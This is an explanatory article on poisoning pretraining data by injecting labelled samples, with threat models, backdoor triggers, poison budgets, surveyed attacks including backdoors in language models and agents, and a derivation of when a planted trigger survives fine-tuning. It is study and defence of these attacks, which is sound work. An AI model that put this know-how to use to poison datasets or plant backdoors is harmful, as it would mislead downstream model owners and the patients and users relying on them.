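# Poisoning a pretraining set by adding labelled samples: the threat to models built by transfer learning

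## Transfer learning, pretraining data and poisoning: the background

In transfer learning, a developer takes a machine learning model already trained for one task and adapts it to another. This needs far less data and computing time than training from scratch, and it is common where labelled examples are scarce, as in medical imaging. Data poisoning is an attack on a model through its training examples. It threatens transfer learning when an attacker gets samples into the data used to train a model that many other people will adapt. Those people never handled the samples and usually cannot inspect them.

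### Labelled samples and pretraining

A labelled sample is an input paired with the answer a model should give for it. In image classification, the input is a photograph and the label is the name of a class, such as "whippet" or "strawberry". A classifier is a model that takes a photograph and returns one class from a fixed list.

Much of the research on images starts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became the standard benchmark, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with one label per photograph and 732 to 1,300 photographs per class. The whole collection is about eleven times larger, but "a model trained on ImageNet" typically means one trained on the 1,000-class benchmark, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions,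 and actions* (2021). The benchmark's classes include 118 breeds of dog.

Training begins with a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its answers, are random. The training program runs a batch of photographs through the network and compares the outputs with the labels using a loss function, a score that rises as the answers get worse. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this over the whole dataset many times. The program treats every label as correct, so a photograph of a dog labelled "parrot" shifts the weights towards the answer "parrot", just as a real photograph of a parrot would.

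Pretraining means training a model that is intended for reuse. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts its usual length at weeks to months, depending on the size of the model and the dataset. Adapting the finished model costs much less than pretraining it.

### How a second task reuses the layers

An image network consists of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. The first layers respond to lines, edges and colour, which occur in medical and ordinary images alike. This is the usual explanation of why reuse works, and *Lightweight deep models based on domain adaptation and network pruning*, a study of breast cancer images, gives it too. All the layers except the last form the feature extractor, which turns a photograph x into a list of numbers, its features, written f(x). The last layer computes a score for each class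 as a weighted sum of the features, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer.

Suppose a company pretrains a classifier on about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes and publishes the weights. A skin clinic has 3,000 photographs of lesions that its doctors have labelled benign or malignant, which is too few to train an accurate network from scratch. The clinic downloads the company's model, replaces the last layer, which has a thousand outputs, with a new one that has two, and trains the new model on its own photographs. This second round of training is called fine-tuning, and it has two main forms.

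In fixed-feature transfer, which some papers call linear probing, the clinic freezes the feature extractor and trains only the new last layer. If f(x) contains 512 numbers, training adjusts 2 × 512 weights and two offsets, 1,026 numbers in all, and the rest of the model keeps the company's values. In full fine-tuning, the clinic starts from the company's values and trains every weight. Developers can also retrain only the last few layers.

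Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared both forms of transfer learning with training from scratch, using 16 network designs on 12 datasets of 2,040 to 75,750 training images. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than fixed features in 179 of the 192 combinations, and more accurate than training from scratch in 189. The benefit was sometimes small. On photographs of car models, the best network reached 93.3% accuracy with pretraining and 92.7% without.

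Fixed features are still in use. A 2026 review, *Exploring Deep Transfer Learning for Medical Image Processing and Analysis*, cites several classification studies in which freezing the pretrained layers reduced overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorise a small training set, while diagnostic accuracy stayed high. *An Empirical Study of Dataset Size Effects on Fine-Tuning Depth*, which examines chest X-rays, describes the choice of how many layers to retrain as largely heuristic. ImageNet is still the typical starting point for medical classifiers, according to Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026) in *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*. A real and much larger counterpart to the clinic is the work of Esteva and colleagues, who fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on 129,450 skin images, according to the review *Skin Cancer Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*.

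The difference between the two forms matters considerably for poisoning. In fixed-feature transfer, the clinic's model keeps the company's feature extractor unchanged, including anything it learned from the pretraining data. In full fine-tuning, training on the clinic's photographs can change the feature extractor, and how much it changes has to be measured by experiment.

### The parties and what each of them sees

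In the example, the company is the model provider, the party that collects the pretraining data, trains the pretrained model and releases it. The clinic is the model owner, the party that fine-tunes the provider's model on its own data and deploys the result.

| Party | In the example | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company with 1.28 million photographs | The pretraining data and the pretrained weights | The clinic's photographs and the finished model |
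| Model owner | The clinic | The pretrained weights, its own 3,000 photographs and the finished model | In most cases, the pretraining data |
| The owner's users | Doctors and patients who submit photographs | The model's answers | The weights and both datasets |
| Attacker | Someone who gets labelled photographs into the company's collection | The samples it adds, and whatever the company has made public | Any hand in the training, at the company or at the clinic |

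The clinic usually receives only the weights. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) opens with an owner like this, a researcher who carefully checks a small set of animal photographs for misleading patterns and then downloads a model pretrained on a large dataset that may be proprietary. The researcher's checks don't cover the large dataset. Publishing it would help less than it might seem, because an owner with a few thousand photographs can't realistically audit a million of someone else's, and the weights are millions of numbers with no readable record of the samples used to train them.

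One provider can also serve many owners. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, warns that the weaknesses of a single foundation model (its term for a large pretrained model with many uses) can affect a wide range of applications and their users. The provider's stage is called upstream, and the owner's fine-tuning and everything after it is called downstream. Terms vary between papers, and Yang and colleagues use "model owners" for those who do the pretraining.

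### Why nobody checks the data item by item

Ideally, developers would collect and label training data in a controlled setting. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) observe in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that many organisations lack the time and money to do this, so some turn to the internet or other untrusted sources. Pretraining makes the problem worse because larger datasets tend to produce better models. NIST cites an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. That is more than any staff could read, so providers automate the collection. As a result, according to Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, models learn from material whose sources are anonymous and unverified.

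ImageNet is among the more carefully labelled datasets. Its makers searched for each category name on several image search engines, in several languages, and then paid crowd workers to say whether each picture showed the object. At least ten workers voted on each picture in an initial sample from every category. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the votes reached a set level of confidence. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. If the training images have the same error rate, roughly 4,000 of the 1.28 million have a wrong label through honest mistakes, and a few hundred deliberate ones would not stand out by their number.

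The workers judged only whether the object was in the picture. Their instructions encouraged them to accept images regardless of clutter or things in front of the object. That is sensible for a dataset that ought to be varied, but it also means that the workers had no reason to reject a photograph with an odd sticker in the corner. Other collections, such as Tiny Images, a set of 80 million small pictures from web searches, had no manual verification. Russakovsky and colleagues say that Tiny Images contains many errors for that reason.

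### Data poisoning and its three aims

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. An adversary who can only insert samples has less power, but this is the power that outsiders plausibly have over a provider that collects data from the web. In a 2020 survey by Kumar and colleagues, cited by both Cinà and colleagues and Goldblum and colleagues, firms that work with machine learning feared poisoning more than any other attack on their models.

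An attacker's crudest goal is to lower a model's overall accuracy. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that tells dogs from parrots. The attacker swaps the labels on part of the training set, which moves the model's boundary between the two classes and raises the error rate across all later photographs. To do this with simple label swaps, the attacker must control a large share of the data, and any provider would easily notice the drop in accuracy when testing the model before release.

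A second aim is to make the model give a chosen wrong answer on a chosen input, such as classifying one particular dog as a parrot, while it classifies nearly everything else correctly. NIST notes that an attacker who sets the labels can attempt this simply by inserting several mislabelled samples. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the error, because the chosen input is probably not among the test images. This aim is harder to achieve against a model built by transfer learning. To mislead the clinic about one patient's lesion, the attacker would have to anticipate that photograph and plant the error in a pretraining dataset that has no "benign" or "malignant" class.

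The third aim is a backdoor, a learned response to a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. In a well-known early demonstration from 2017, Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign classifier that misclassified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a small yellow square on it. To create a backdoor, some training images carry both the trigger and the attacker's label, but their contents are otherwise varied and do not match that label. The trigger is the only thing that ties these images to the label, and it is easy to learn, so the model learns a strong association between the trigger and the label. This association does not affect images without the trigger, so the model passes its tests. Somebody also has to put the trigger into an input after the model is in use. At the clinic, this could mean putting a yellow sticker on the skin beside the lesion.

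Goldblum and colleagues treat the poisoning of pretraining data as a separate setting, in which the attacker creates a backdoored feature extractor but has no control over the victim's fine-tuning. At most part of the backdoor can carry over to the victim's model. If the company's model has learned to label images containing a yellow square "whippet", the clinic's model cannot output "whippet", because the clinic discarded that label with the old last layer. But its feature extractor may still react strongly to yellow squares. The new last layer then turns that reaction into a push towards "benign" or "malignant", and an attacker who never sees the clinic's data may be unable to tell in advance which.

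### Attack success rate

Researchers measure attacks of this kind by the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attack has its effect. They do not all mean the same effect. Salman and colleagues count the photographs that the model classifies correctly at first and wrongly once the trigger is on them. With C for the classifier, T for the act of adding the trigger, and y for the true label of a photograph x, their definition is

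Pr[ C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y ],

the probability of a wrong answer with the trigger, given a right answer without it. Other studies count only the inputs that end up in a class the attacker picked beforehand.

The two measures can differ widely for the same model. Suppose the clinic tests the model on 1,000 photographs and it gets 900 right, 600 of them benign and 300 malignant, and that a yellow sticker makes it answer "benign" every time. The sticker turns 300 right answers into wrong ones, so the rate is 300 out of 900, or 33%, by the definition of Salman and colleagues. A study that measured how often the sticker makes the model label a malignant lesion benign would report 100%.

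The rate also needs a baseline, because a sticker hides part of the picture and may cause errors even in a model that was never poisoned. Salman and colleagues therefore measure the same rate on models pretrained on clean data. If such a model at the clinic also classified 900 photographs correctly, and the sticker made it misclassify 45 of them, its rate would be 5%. Only 28 of the poisoned model's 33 percentage points would then be due to the poisoning.

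## What the attacker controls, and how this differs from classic data poisoning

An attacker who poisons pretraining data by injection adds new labelled samples to the provider's collection. The attacker does not change or remove existing samples, and has no other influence on the provider's or the owner's training. These restrictions distinguish this attack from most in the research literature, including many that researchers call attacks on transfer learning.

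### The threat model in symbols

Call the provider's clean samples D_c and the attacker's samples D_p. The provider trains on both together:

D_u = D_c ∪ D_p, with |D_p| ≤ ε|D_c|.

The vertical bars denote the number of samples in a set, and ε is the poison budget, the maximum number of samples the attacker can add, as a fraction of the clean data. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, measure the budget the same way. They consider adding samples more realistic than changing existing ones, because changing them would require breaking into the defender's database.

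The provider's training searches for the weights with the lowest loss on the combined set. The owner's fine-tuning then starts from those weights:

θ_u = argmin_θ L_u(D_c ∪ D_p; θ)

θ_d = FT(θ_u, D_d)

Here θ_u and θ_d are the weights of the pretrained model and the finished model, D_d is the owner's clean data, and FT stands for all of fine-tuning, including replacing the last layer. The attacker chooses D_p to maximize A(θ_d), a measure of the attack's success. For a backdoor, A could be the attack success rate. The attacker would also want both models to stay accurate on ordinary inputs, so that they pass their tests.

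The poison therefore takes effect through two training runs, rather than one as in classic data poisoning. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), for example, the learner minimises its loss on D ∪ D_p instead of D, and the attack acts on the resulting model.

The second training run can weaken the poison's effect considerably. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies text that an attacker injects through public discussions. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, a 65-million-parameter language model shifted 18.6 percentage points towards the attacker's preferred answer after pretraining, compared with a clean model of the same size. After instruction tuning, the shift was 7.4 points.

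The second run also makes the best poison harder to compute. Goldblum and colleagues describe classic poisoning as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the attacker searches for the samples that best serve its goal after the victim trains on them. To improve a sample, the attacker must work out how a small change would alter the trained weights, and for a neural network even approximating this takes a lot of computation. An upstream attacker would also have to follow that change through fine-tuning on D_d, which it has never seen and can at best replace with a stand-in.

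### From fractions to counts

Percentages make poison budgets look smaller than they are. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training photographs, so a budget of 0.01% is 128 photographs, 0.1% is 1,281, and 1% is 12,811. The attacker may also concentrate the poison in one class. If all 128 photographs are labelled "whippet", they equal 10% to 17% of the clean photographs in that class, depending on its size.

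According to *Mithridates* (2023), an attacker's costs are roughly proportional to the number of samples it compromises, since it has to maintain accounts and get past moderators. Data collectors may also limit how much they take from one source.

The effect of an attack may depend on the number of poisoned samples or on the fraction of the dataset they make up. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the number determines the effect for large language models. If the same were true of labelled images, a provider could not protect itself by collecting more clean data, and an experiment on a small dataset would overstate the fraction needed to poison a large one. It is therefore best to read every poisoning budget as both a number and a fraction.

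### What the attacker can choose

In a presentation of NIST's work on attacks, Vassilev lists four capabilities an attacker may have: control over the training set, control over the model, control over the source code, and query access (the ability to submit inputs and see the answers). An attacker who injects samples has a small degree of control over the training set, and may also have query access to the finished model if the owner offers it as a public service.

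Within that limit, the attacker can submit any inputs it likes, including ordinary photographs, photographs with a trigger, and photographs in which an optimisation program has slightly changed many pixels. It can also choose how to deliver them. Goldblum and colleagues call it passive manipulation when outsiders leave samples on the web for a collection program to find, and active manipulation when they send samples directly to whoever compiles the dataset. Passive delivery is less certain because the provider's program will probably miss some of the pictures, so the attacker may have to post many more than it needs.

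The attacker decides how many samples to add, up to its budget, and when to add them. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) considers both the start of training and a later update of a trained model. If a provider publishes new versions, the poison affects only those trained after it was added, so owners who built on an earlier version are safe until they upgrade.

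### What the attacker cannot choose

The attacker has no control over the following:

- The clean samples. All of D_c stays in the training set with its original labels, so the provider's real photographs continue to teach the model the correct answers.
- The network's architecture and the loss function.
- The order of training. Training programs usually shuffle the data and process it in batches. With 128 poisoned photographs among 1.28 million, and 256 photographs to a batch, only about one batch in 39 would contain any poison. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, mention an earlier attack that needs poison to fill at least 12.5% of every batch. An outsider could not arrange that.
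- The owner's data and the owner's classes.
- The method of fine-tuning. The owner decides whether to freeze the feature extractor, how long to train and at what learning rate.

An attacker may know which architecture a provider favours, or guess that an owner will fine-tune on a public dataset, without controlling either choice. Studies differ widely in how much knowledge they assume the attacker has. *Witches' Brew* (2020) at first assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture, but not its starting weights, its batches or the random changes the victim makes to images during training. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the feature extractor and all its weights.

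That last assumption is reasonable for an attack on an owner who uses a well-known public model. It does not fit an attack on the provider, because the final pretrained weights do not exist when the attacker submits its samples. The attacker could train a substitute model on similar data and use it to design the poisoned samples. If the provider later publishes the weights, the attacker can download them and check whether the backdoor works, but it cannot correct a failure until the provider trains again.

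### Three degrees of control over labels

An attacker who can choose labels freely can pair any picture with any class in the provider's list. This could happen if the provider takes its labels from tags that contributors write. The attacker can then submit a photograph of a cat with a yellow square on it under the label "whippet". This is dirty-label poison, because a human checker would see that the label is wrong.

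If people check the labels, the attacker needs clean-label poison, whose labels a checker would accept as correct. An example is a photograph of a whippet with a yellow square on it, labelled "whippet". This poison is likely to be weaker, because the model can learn "whippet" from the dog and ignore the square. ImageNet's voting procedure is close to such a check, since it would exclude most of the cats labelled "whippet" but not a whippet with a yellow square.

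Poison is clean-label only if its images look natural and correctly labelled. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), which benchmarks attacks under common conditions, concludes that some attacks described as clean-label do not meet this standard. The results of those attacks are therefore weak evidence that they would work against a provider that checks its images by eye.

The attacker has the least control when somebody else assigns the label. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of malware detectors, whose makers often take their labels from other companies' antivirus programs. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) models this situation. An existing classifier labels malicious files that an attacker has disguised, and the files then enter the training set of a new classifier. The fraction of these added files that the existing classifier mislabels as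 benign is τ. Every added file is poison when τ = 1, whereas at τ = 0 they are all labelled correctly and just give the defender useful training examples. The attacker therefore controls the labels only to the extent that it can fool the labeller. The same would apply if a provider of image models used an older model to label new photographs.

### When the provider has no class for the target

Every label in D_p must come from the provider's list of classes, which may not include the answer the attacker wants, such as the skin clinic's "benign". Classic poisoning does not have this obstacle, because the attacker poisons the same model it wants to mislead.

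The obstacle is smaller when the two lists overlap. Suppose an owner fine-tunes the provider's model to recognise dog breeds for a pet insurer. Poisoned samples labelled "whippet" may have trained the feature extractor to produce similar features for triggered pictures and real whippets. Fine-tuning on the insurer's own whippet photographs then trains the new last layer to output "whippet" for those features.

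If the provider's classes don't include the attacker's target, the attacker can use the most similar class, though it may not find a close one. It can also accept any wrong answer, the effect that Salman and colleagues measure. An attacker with query access can submit triggered photographs to the clinic's finished model to find out whether the trigger pushes the answer towards "benign" or "malignant". It can then decide whether that direction is useful, though it cannot change it.

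Latent backdoors address this problem directly, but they assume an attacker who controls the provider's training. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019) describes them as planted in the provider's model for a target class and activated by the owner's transfer learning.

### "Poisoning transfer learning" often means poisoning the owner

Cinà and colleagues divide research on poisoning into three scenarios. The victim trains a model from scratch on poisoned data, fine-tunes a downloaded model on poisoned data, or leaves the training to an untrustworthy third party. The case of an honest provider with poisoned data combines parts of the first and third scenarios. The provider is in the position of the victim who trains from scratch, and the owner receives a compromised model, as in the third scenario, but from a provider who meant no harm.

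Papers whose titles mention poisoning and transfer learning are commonly about poisoned fine-tuning data. The abstract of *Pre-Training Robust Feature Extractor Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning Attacks*, for instance, describes attackers who use a pretrained model to design samples and then inject them into "re-training datasets". *Osmosis Distillation* (2026) concerns a synthetic dataset that a malicious third party offers to people who want to speed up their fine-tuning. The attacker's aim is model hijacking, which makes the victim's model perform an extra task for the attacker. The word "owner" can add to the confusion, since in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (2021) it means whoever trained the attacked model, whether or not a pretrained model was involved.

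The best-known example is the attack of Shafahi and colleagues. The attacker picks one test photograph t that it wants the victim to misclassify, such as a fish. It also picks a base photograph b from the class it wants as the answer, such as a dog. It then searches for a picture p:

p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The term containing t draws the features of p towards those of the fish. The term containing b keeps the pixels of p close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A person who looks at p sees a dog and labels it as one. When the victim trains a new last layer, the class boundary has to shift to put p on the dog side. The fish has nearly the same features as p, so it tends to end up on the dog side too.

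With a frozen feature extractor, one such picture was enough. Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target, on an ImageNet-pretrained network whose last layer they trained on 900 dogs and 900 fish. The attack succeeded every time, and the model's accuracy on other pictures, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. They caution that the success rate will not generally be 100% on other tasks. Their last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and was trained on only 1,801 pictures, including the poison, so it could fit them all.

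When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers, one poisoned picture was not enough. The early layers changed and moved the poisoned picture, p, back among pictures of its own class, while the target stayed where it was. The researchers then used 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint copy of the target laid over it, and made the model mistake a bird for a dog in about 60% of trials. This experiment used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes.

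The figures of one picture and 50 can't be used to estimate how many poisoned pictures an attack on a provider would need. In both experiments the poison was in the victim's own training set, and the attacker designed it for a known feature extractor and a known target photograph. Pretraining normally starts from random weights, and *MetaPoison* (2020) states that attacks of this kind, known as feature collisions, fail when the victim trains from scratch.

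Later work shows that this claim is too broad for related attacks. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned pictures, so that their average falls on the target. A linear classifier that gives several points the same label also gives it to every point between them, so the attack can work even when the attacker does not know the exact network. The attacker still puts the poison in the fine-tuning set, and the paper normally assumes that the attacker knows which data the feature extractor was trained on. The attack improves on that of *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), which also poisons the victim's own set but does not keep the target at the centre. *Bullseye Polytope* cites benchmark results for training from scratch, in which its attack succeeded less than 3% of the time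 on CIFAR-10 but 44% of the time on TinyImageNet, a larger set of images.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, study an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy, and state that the feature extractor is trustworthy. The attacker knows the training data, the pretrained weights and the training procedure. The attacker first finds weights for the last layer that classify badly, then computes poison whose gradient at those weights cancels the gradient of the clean data, so that training tends to converge to them.

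Lu and colleagues added 1,500 poisoned pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000, an increase of 3%. Accuracy fell by 29.54 percentage points when the feature extractor had also been trained on CIFAR-10, and by 39.35 points, from 93.03% to 53.68%, when it had been trained on ImageNet. This attack did not restrict how the pictures looked. They resembled noise, and some values were about 100 times larger than in normal images, so a simple check would find them. When the same attack had to produce pictures close to real ones, accuracy fell by only 2.50 and 4.40 points.

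A different method, which first computes harmful features and then searches for images that produce them, was more effective under a similar restriction. At its strictest setting, it reduced accuracy by 6.30 points with the CIFAR-10 extractor and 21.53 points with the ImageNet extractor. A fixed, clean feature extractor therefore gives model owners little protection from poison in their own data. But these experiments do not test the case where the owner's data are clean and the provider's are poisoned.

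### How the neighbouring attacks compare

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | Who trains on it or with it | Training runs before the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection into pretraining data | New labelled samples | The provider, and then the owner fine-tunes | Two |
| Injection into the victim's own training set | New samples, usually labelled | The victim | One |
| Modification | Altered versions of existing samples | The victim | Usually one |
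| Label-only poisoning | New labels for existing inputs | The victim | Usually one |
| Unlabelled injection into pretraining data | New inputs without labels | The provider, and then the owner trains a classifier | Two |
| Weight poisoning | A pretrained model | The attacker, and then the owner fine-tunes | Two, one of them under the attacker's control |

Older definitions of poisoning do not separate injecting samples from modifying them. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), for example, includes inserting, editing and removing training points. The difference matters most when the attacker can alter much of the training data. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the attacker may slightly change any training sample, so the victim may have no clean data left. An attacker who can only inject samples cannot do this, because the original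 clean samples remain.

At small budgets, the difference between altering and adding samples matters much less. Someone who alters 128 of ImageNet's photographs removes only 0.01% of the clean data, so the result is a fair guide to what 128 added photographs would do. *Witches' Brew* is therefore informative about added samples, since its attacker usually alters less than 1% of the images. Goldblum and colleagues credit it with the first targeted poisoning of a model trained from scratch on ImageNet. However, nobody fine-tunes the model before the test, so the paper covers only the provider's half of the problem.

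In label-only poisoning, the attacker can change the labels but not the pictures, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, consider crowd workers who submit false labels. Their method, FLIP, first trains a model with an ordinary backdoor and records how its weights change. It then searches for labels that would make training on clean pictures change the weights in nearly the same way, and flips the labels that have the most effect. A model trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 false labels (2% of the total) and no trigger in any training picture gave the attacker's chosen label to 99.4% of test pictures containing the trigger, while its ordinary accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points.

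Jha and colleagues cite ImageNet as an example of crowd-sourced labelling, but FLIP would be difficult there because workers voted yes or no and could not directly move a picture from one class to another.

FLIP changes existing labels, so it is a form of modification. Jha and colleagues also tested knowledge distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers without passing on its weights. They took a backdoored model that gave the chosen answer to 99.8% of triggered pictures, and used its answers on clean pictures as labels for a new model. The new model gave the chosen answer to only 0.2% of triggered pictures. This result does not carry over to fine-tuning, where the owner keeps the weights, but it shows that a backdoor can fail to transfer to a second model. Jha and colleagues also designed a version of FLIP that survives distillation.

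Unlabelled injection targets providers who pretrain without labels. The attacker doesn't need to control labels and isn't restricted to the provider's list of classes, since there is none. In *PoisonedEncoder* (2022), for example, the attacker picks inputs and target classes in the owner's task. The attack also works differently because the model learns from relations between pictures. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) examines a mixed case, in which a learner has a few labelled pictures and guesses the labels of many others. Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data succeeded quickly when the attacker knew the weights from which training resumed. An outsider who targets a new pretraining run doesn't have that advantage.

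Weight poisoning gives the attacker much more power, since it trains or edits the pretrained model itself. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, write its goal as

θ_P = argmin L_P(FT(θ)),

where L_P is low when the fine-tuned model gives the attacker's answer to triggered inputs. The attacker chooses θ directly. An attacker who injects samples can influence it only through the provider's training, alongside all the clean data.

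Experiments by Kurita and colleagues suggest how much control over training can help an attacker. They planted rare words as triggers in a language model and then fine-tuned it on clean film reviews. When the attacker had only reviews from another source, ordinary training on poisoned data made the final model label 14.5% of triggered negative reviews as positive, compared with 4.2% for a clean model. The figure rose to 99.8% when they added a term to the loss function that reduces the conflict between the backdoor and later fine-tuning, a change an outsider cannot make. The advantage varies, since ordinary poisoned training reached 100% with two other sources of reviews. Even in those tests, the experimenters ran the training and placed the trigger in half of the poisoning examples.

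A malicious provider can also change the learning rate or batch size, as in *BadNets* (2017), or build a model that leaks facts about the owner's data, as in *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (Tian, 2023). Some threat models look similar to upstream injection because the attacker loses control once the model is public. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), the attacker has no access to the users' fine-tuning data or methods, but it has already planted the backdoor in the weights.

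Two studies can differ just as much in the size of the attacker's poisoning budget. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors in AI agents survived fine-tuning on thousands of clean samples, with success rates above 90% on one benchmark and of 100% on another. The compromised models had been trained on data that was 50% and 25% poison. An outsider could hardly supply that share of a provider's training data, so these results show that a strong backdoor can persist, but not whether a small injection can create one.

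### Five questions for placing a study

Few experiments match the threat model in every respect. The answers to five questions determine how much a result says about it.

1. Did the attacker add samples or alter existing ones? A study that alters a small fraction is close to injection. One that alters most of the dataset is not.
2. Who chose the labels? A result with free labels applies to providers who accept labels from contributors, and may overstate the danger to providers who check them.
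3. Who ran the training? If the attacker did, the result is closer to an upper limit on what injection could achieve, unless the training was ordinary and the budget small.
4. Were the fine-tuning data clean? If the owner's data contained poison, the study does not show that an effect survived from the provider's stage.
5. How did the researchers measure success? Some report one of the two kinds of attack success rate, and others record a loss of overall accuracy. They may also test the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model or both, and only a test after fine-tuning, with a clean model for comparison, measures the harm to an owner.

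## Theory: when an injected association survives fine-tuning

A backdoor planted in pretraining affects the owner's model only if it survives fine-tuning on data that the attacker never touched. Salman and colleagues motivate their experiments with a short algebraic derivation of when this happens for a linear classifier.

### The span argument

A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x, a weighted sum of the input's numbers, and the sign of the score determines the class. Adding a pattern v to the input changes the score by w·v. If |w·v| is large, the model has a strong association with v, as a backdoored model has with its trigger.

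The owner starts from the provider's weights and trains on its own examples, each an input x with a label y of 0 or 1. For the logistic loss, a common choice for two classes, the gradient on one example is

(σ(w·x) − y) x,

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts a score into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, the error in the model's prediction. Each training step therefore adds some multiple of x to the weights. After any number of steps, the total change is a sum of multiples of the owner's examples. The set of all such sums is called the span of the data.

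Now suppose the trigger v is orthogonal to the owner's data, meaning v·x = 0 for every example. Then no fine-tuning step can change w·v, and the association stays exactly as strong as in the provider's model. The same is true for the squared loss, since its gradient is also a multiple of x.

Suppose a provider's model has the weights (1, 0.5, 3), and the third coordinate of its input is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. One of the owner's examples is (1, −1, 0) with the label 1. The model gives it a score of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62, so the error is −0.38. With a learning rate of 1, the step adds 0.38 × (1, −1, 0), and the weights become (1.38, 0.12, 3). The third weight is still 3, and none of the owner's other examples can change it because their third coordinate is also 0.

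Suppose fine-tuning ends with the weights (2, −1, 3). The input (−1, −1, 0) scores −2 + 1 + 0 = −1. Adding the trigger changes the input to (−1, −1, 1), which scores −2 + 1 + 3 = 2, so the predicted class changes.

Salman and colleagues assume that the owner has fewer examples than each input has dimensions. Since n examples span at most n dimensions, some directions must be orthogonal to all of them, but the attacker's trigger may not lie in one of those directions. An attacker who has never seen the owner's data can only choose a pattern that is likely to be absent from it.

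### Weight decay and triggers in the owner's data

Many training programs use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Training on the owner's examples restores the weights that the model needs, but it doesn't restore the weight on a trigger that is absent from those examples.

Suppose the factor is 0.999 and the first two weights stay at 2 and −1. After 1,000 steps the third weight is 3 × 0.999^1000, or about 1.10, so the triggered input scores 0.10 and still changes class. After 2,000 steps the weight is about 0.41 and the score is −0.59, so the trigger no longer works on this input. It stops working at step 1,099, when the weight drops below 1. An input that the model had classified less confidently would remain vulnerable for longer.

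A factor of 0.999 per step is severe for fine-tuning. Weight decay shrinks an unused weight at each step by a fraction roughly equal to the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues fine-tuned on 970 photographs of cats and dogs with a learning rate of 0.005 and a weight decay of 0.00005, for 25 passes in batches of 256. An unused weight would lose less than 0.1% of its value over those roughly 100 steps. Weight decay therefore gives an owner practically no protection in short fine-tuning runs with settings like these.

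Fine-tuning weakens the association much faster when the training data contain the trigger. Suppose the owner adds the trigger at random to examples of both classes, so that it is uncorrelated with the label. Two such examples are (−1, −1, 1) with label 0 and (1, 1, 1) with label 1. At the weights (2, −1, 3), the model scores them 2 and 4. It gets the first badly wrong, and the gradient lowers the third weight by 0.88 at a learning rate of 1. It already gets the second right, so that gradient raises the weight by only 0.02. With the other weights fixed, three passes over this pair lower the third weight from 3 to 0.90, and adding the trigger to (−1, −1, 0) then no longer changes its predicted class. The two gradients balance only when the weight reaches zero.

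The owner must know the trigger to do this deliberately, or happen to have it in the data. Even then, the linear result is too optimistic for some networks. When Salman and colleagues tried this on image models, it removed the backdoor under full fine-tuning but not completely under fixed-feature transfer.

### The minimum poison for a chosen set of weights

The example started with a weight of 3 on the trigger. The poison has to produce that weight during the provider's training. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) study how much poison an attacker needs to make training produce a particular set of weights.

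Training can settle at the weights w only if the gradient there is zero. Let g_c be the average gradient of the clean samples at w, and g_p that of the poisoned samples. With a poison budget of ε, the condition is

g_c + ε g_p = 0.

The attack on pretrained feature extractors in the previous section relies on this condition, known as gradient cancelling. With a small budget, the poisoned samples must produce large gradients, but logistic regression limits how large those gradients can be in the relevant direction.

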